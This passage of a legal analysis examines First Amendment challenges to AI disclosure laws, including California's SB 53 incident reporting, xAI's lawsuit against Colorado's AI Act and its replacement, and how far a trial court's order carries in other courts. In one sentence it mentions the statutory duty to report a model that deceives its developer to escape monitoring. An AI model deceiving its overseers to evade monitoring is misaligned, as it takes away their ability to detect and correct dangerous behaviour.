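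The Ninth Circuit has been stricter. In *NetChoice*, it applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies give child-safety reports to the Attorney General on request, even though the law kept those reports confidential. A requirement to submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks looks uncomfortably similar, since it also makes a company tell the government how dangerous it thinks its product is.

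A requirement to report incidents should be safer from a First Amendment challenge. The developer gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Most of that resembles a report of an industrial accident. One type of incident requires judgement, though the developer is still reporting something that has happened. It must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

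### xAI's case against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was about discrimination. It covered "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", along with several duties to disclose:

- Businesses using a system would receive documentation of its known or foreseeable discrimination risks, and of how the developer had tested for bias and reduced it.
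- The public would get a statement on the developer's website summarising how it managed those risks.
- The Attorney General would hear within 90 days if the developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, and could demand the documentation at any time.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before any of this took effect. It objected to the duty of care as an attempt to change what Grok says, and brought a separate claim against the disclosures. As in California, it argued that they were content-based and not commercial speech. It also had arguments that were unavailable or much weaker against AB 2013. The Act's definition of discrimination left out efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and a developer would have had to use that definition in describing its risks. xAI said it did not share the view of equality behind the exception. It added that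 researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure fairness and do not agree on which to use.

These are good arguments. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue, and Colorado did almost exactly that. The public statement also described how a company managed risks across types of systems, so it was less closely tied to any one product than a training-data summary is.

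However, some of what xAI wrote could help California. To show what "purely factual" means, the company cited disclosures that courts had accepted, including calorie counts and the country of origin of meat. The number of data points in a dataset and the source of the data are very similar kinds of information. These examples are more telling because xAI used its complaint to argue for striking down as much as possible.

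No court has ruled on any of this. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, but based its support on the company's equal protection claim, which is separate from compelled speech. Three days later the court approved an agreement to pause the case. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Colorado may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days after the ruling. The order does not limit this protection to violations by xAI, and it also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

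Colorado's new law, signed on 14 May, drops the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory impact assessments, according to Davis Polk (2026). It focuses on telling people about automated decisions that go against them, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the Attorney General finishes writing the rules in time. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. As of 16 November, xAI had not done so.

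The National Law Review (2026) judged that the replacement makes many of xAI's claims moot. These probably include xAI's objection to reporting on algorithmic discrimination, since the replacement drops the obligations behind that objection. The new disclosures look much easier to defend. A loan applicant is a party to a potential transaction, and the fact that software influenced the refusal is information about that transaction. Federal law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants their reasons.

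The repeal may have spared other states an unhelpful precedent. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that when a court strikes down a badly designed statute, its decision can make better statutes harder to defend. A ruling that Colorado had forced developers to take sides on race and equality might have included broad statements about AI disclosures that companies could have quoted against SB 53.

### What weight the ruling has in other courts

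Judge Bernal's order does not bind any other judge. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent, even for the same judge in a different case. Another judge in the same district could hear a challenge to SB 53 and reject Judge Bernal's analysis of commercial speech, but would still have to follow *Stolfi*, *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* because the Ninth Circuit decided them.

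Other judges may still find the order persuasive, particularly while there are so few decisions on AI disclosure. They could easily adopt its explanation of why training data matters to someone choosing a model, which does not depend on the evidence. Its conclusion that xAI had not shown a likelihood of success is much less useful in other cases, because it reflects what one company presented to one judge at an early stage. In the compelled-disclosure part of its Colorado complaint, xAI relied on *NetChoice v. Weiser* and did not mention the California order. *Weiser*, a 2025 decision by another trial judge in Colorado, does not bind the court there either.

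Outside the Ninth Circuit, even the precedents behind the order are only persuasive. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit and New York is in the Second, which has its own decisions on disclosure. The Second Circuit's milk-labelling case would be a problem for New York if the state could defend the RAISE Act only by citing public curiosity. But in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the same court applied Zauderer to a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury, even though nobody had deceived buyers and the law's main aim was to keep mercury out of the environment. New York could therefore ask for a more lenient test than the one Judge Bernal used, and could defend the law as a safety measure without claiming that it mainly serves consumers. However, the presence of mercury in a light bulb is an established fact, so the decision would help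 New York more with incident reports than with predictions of catastrophe.
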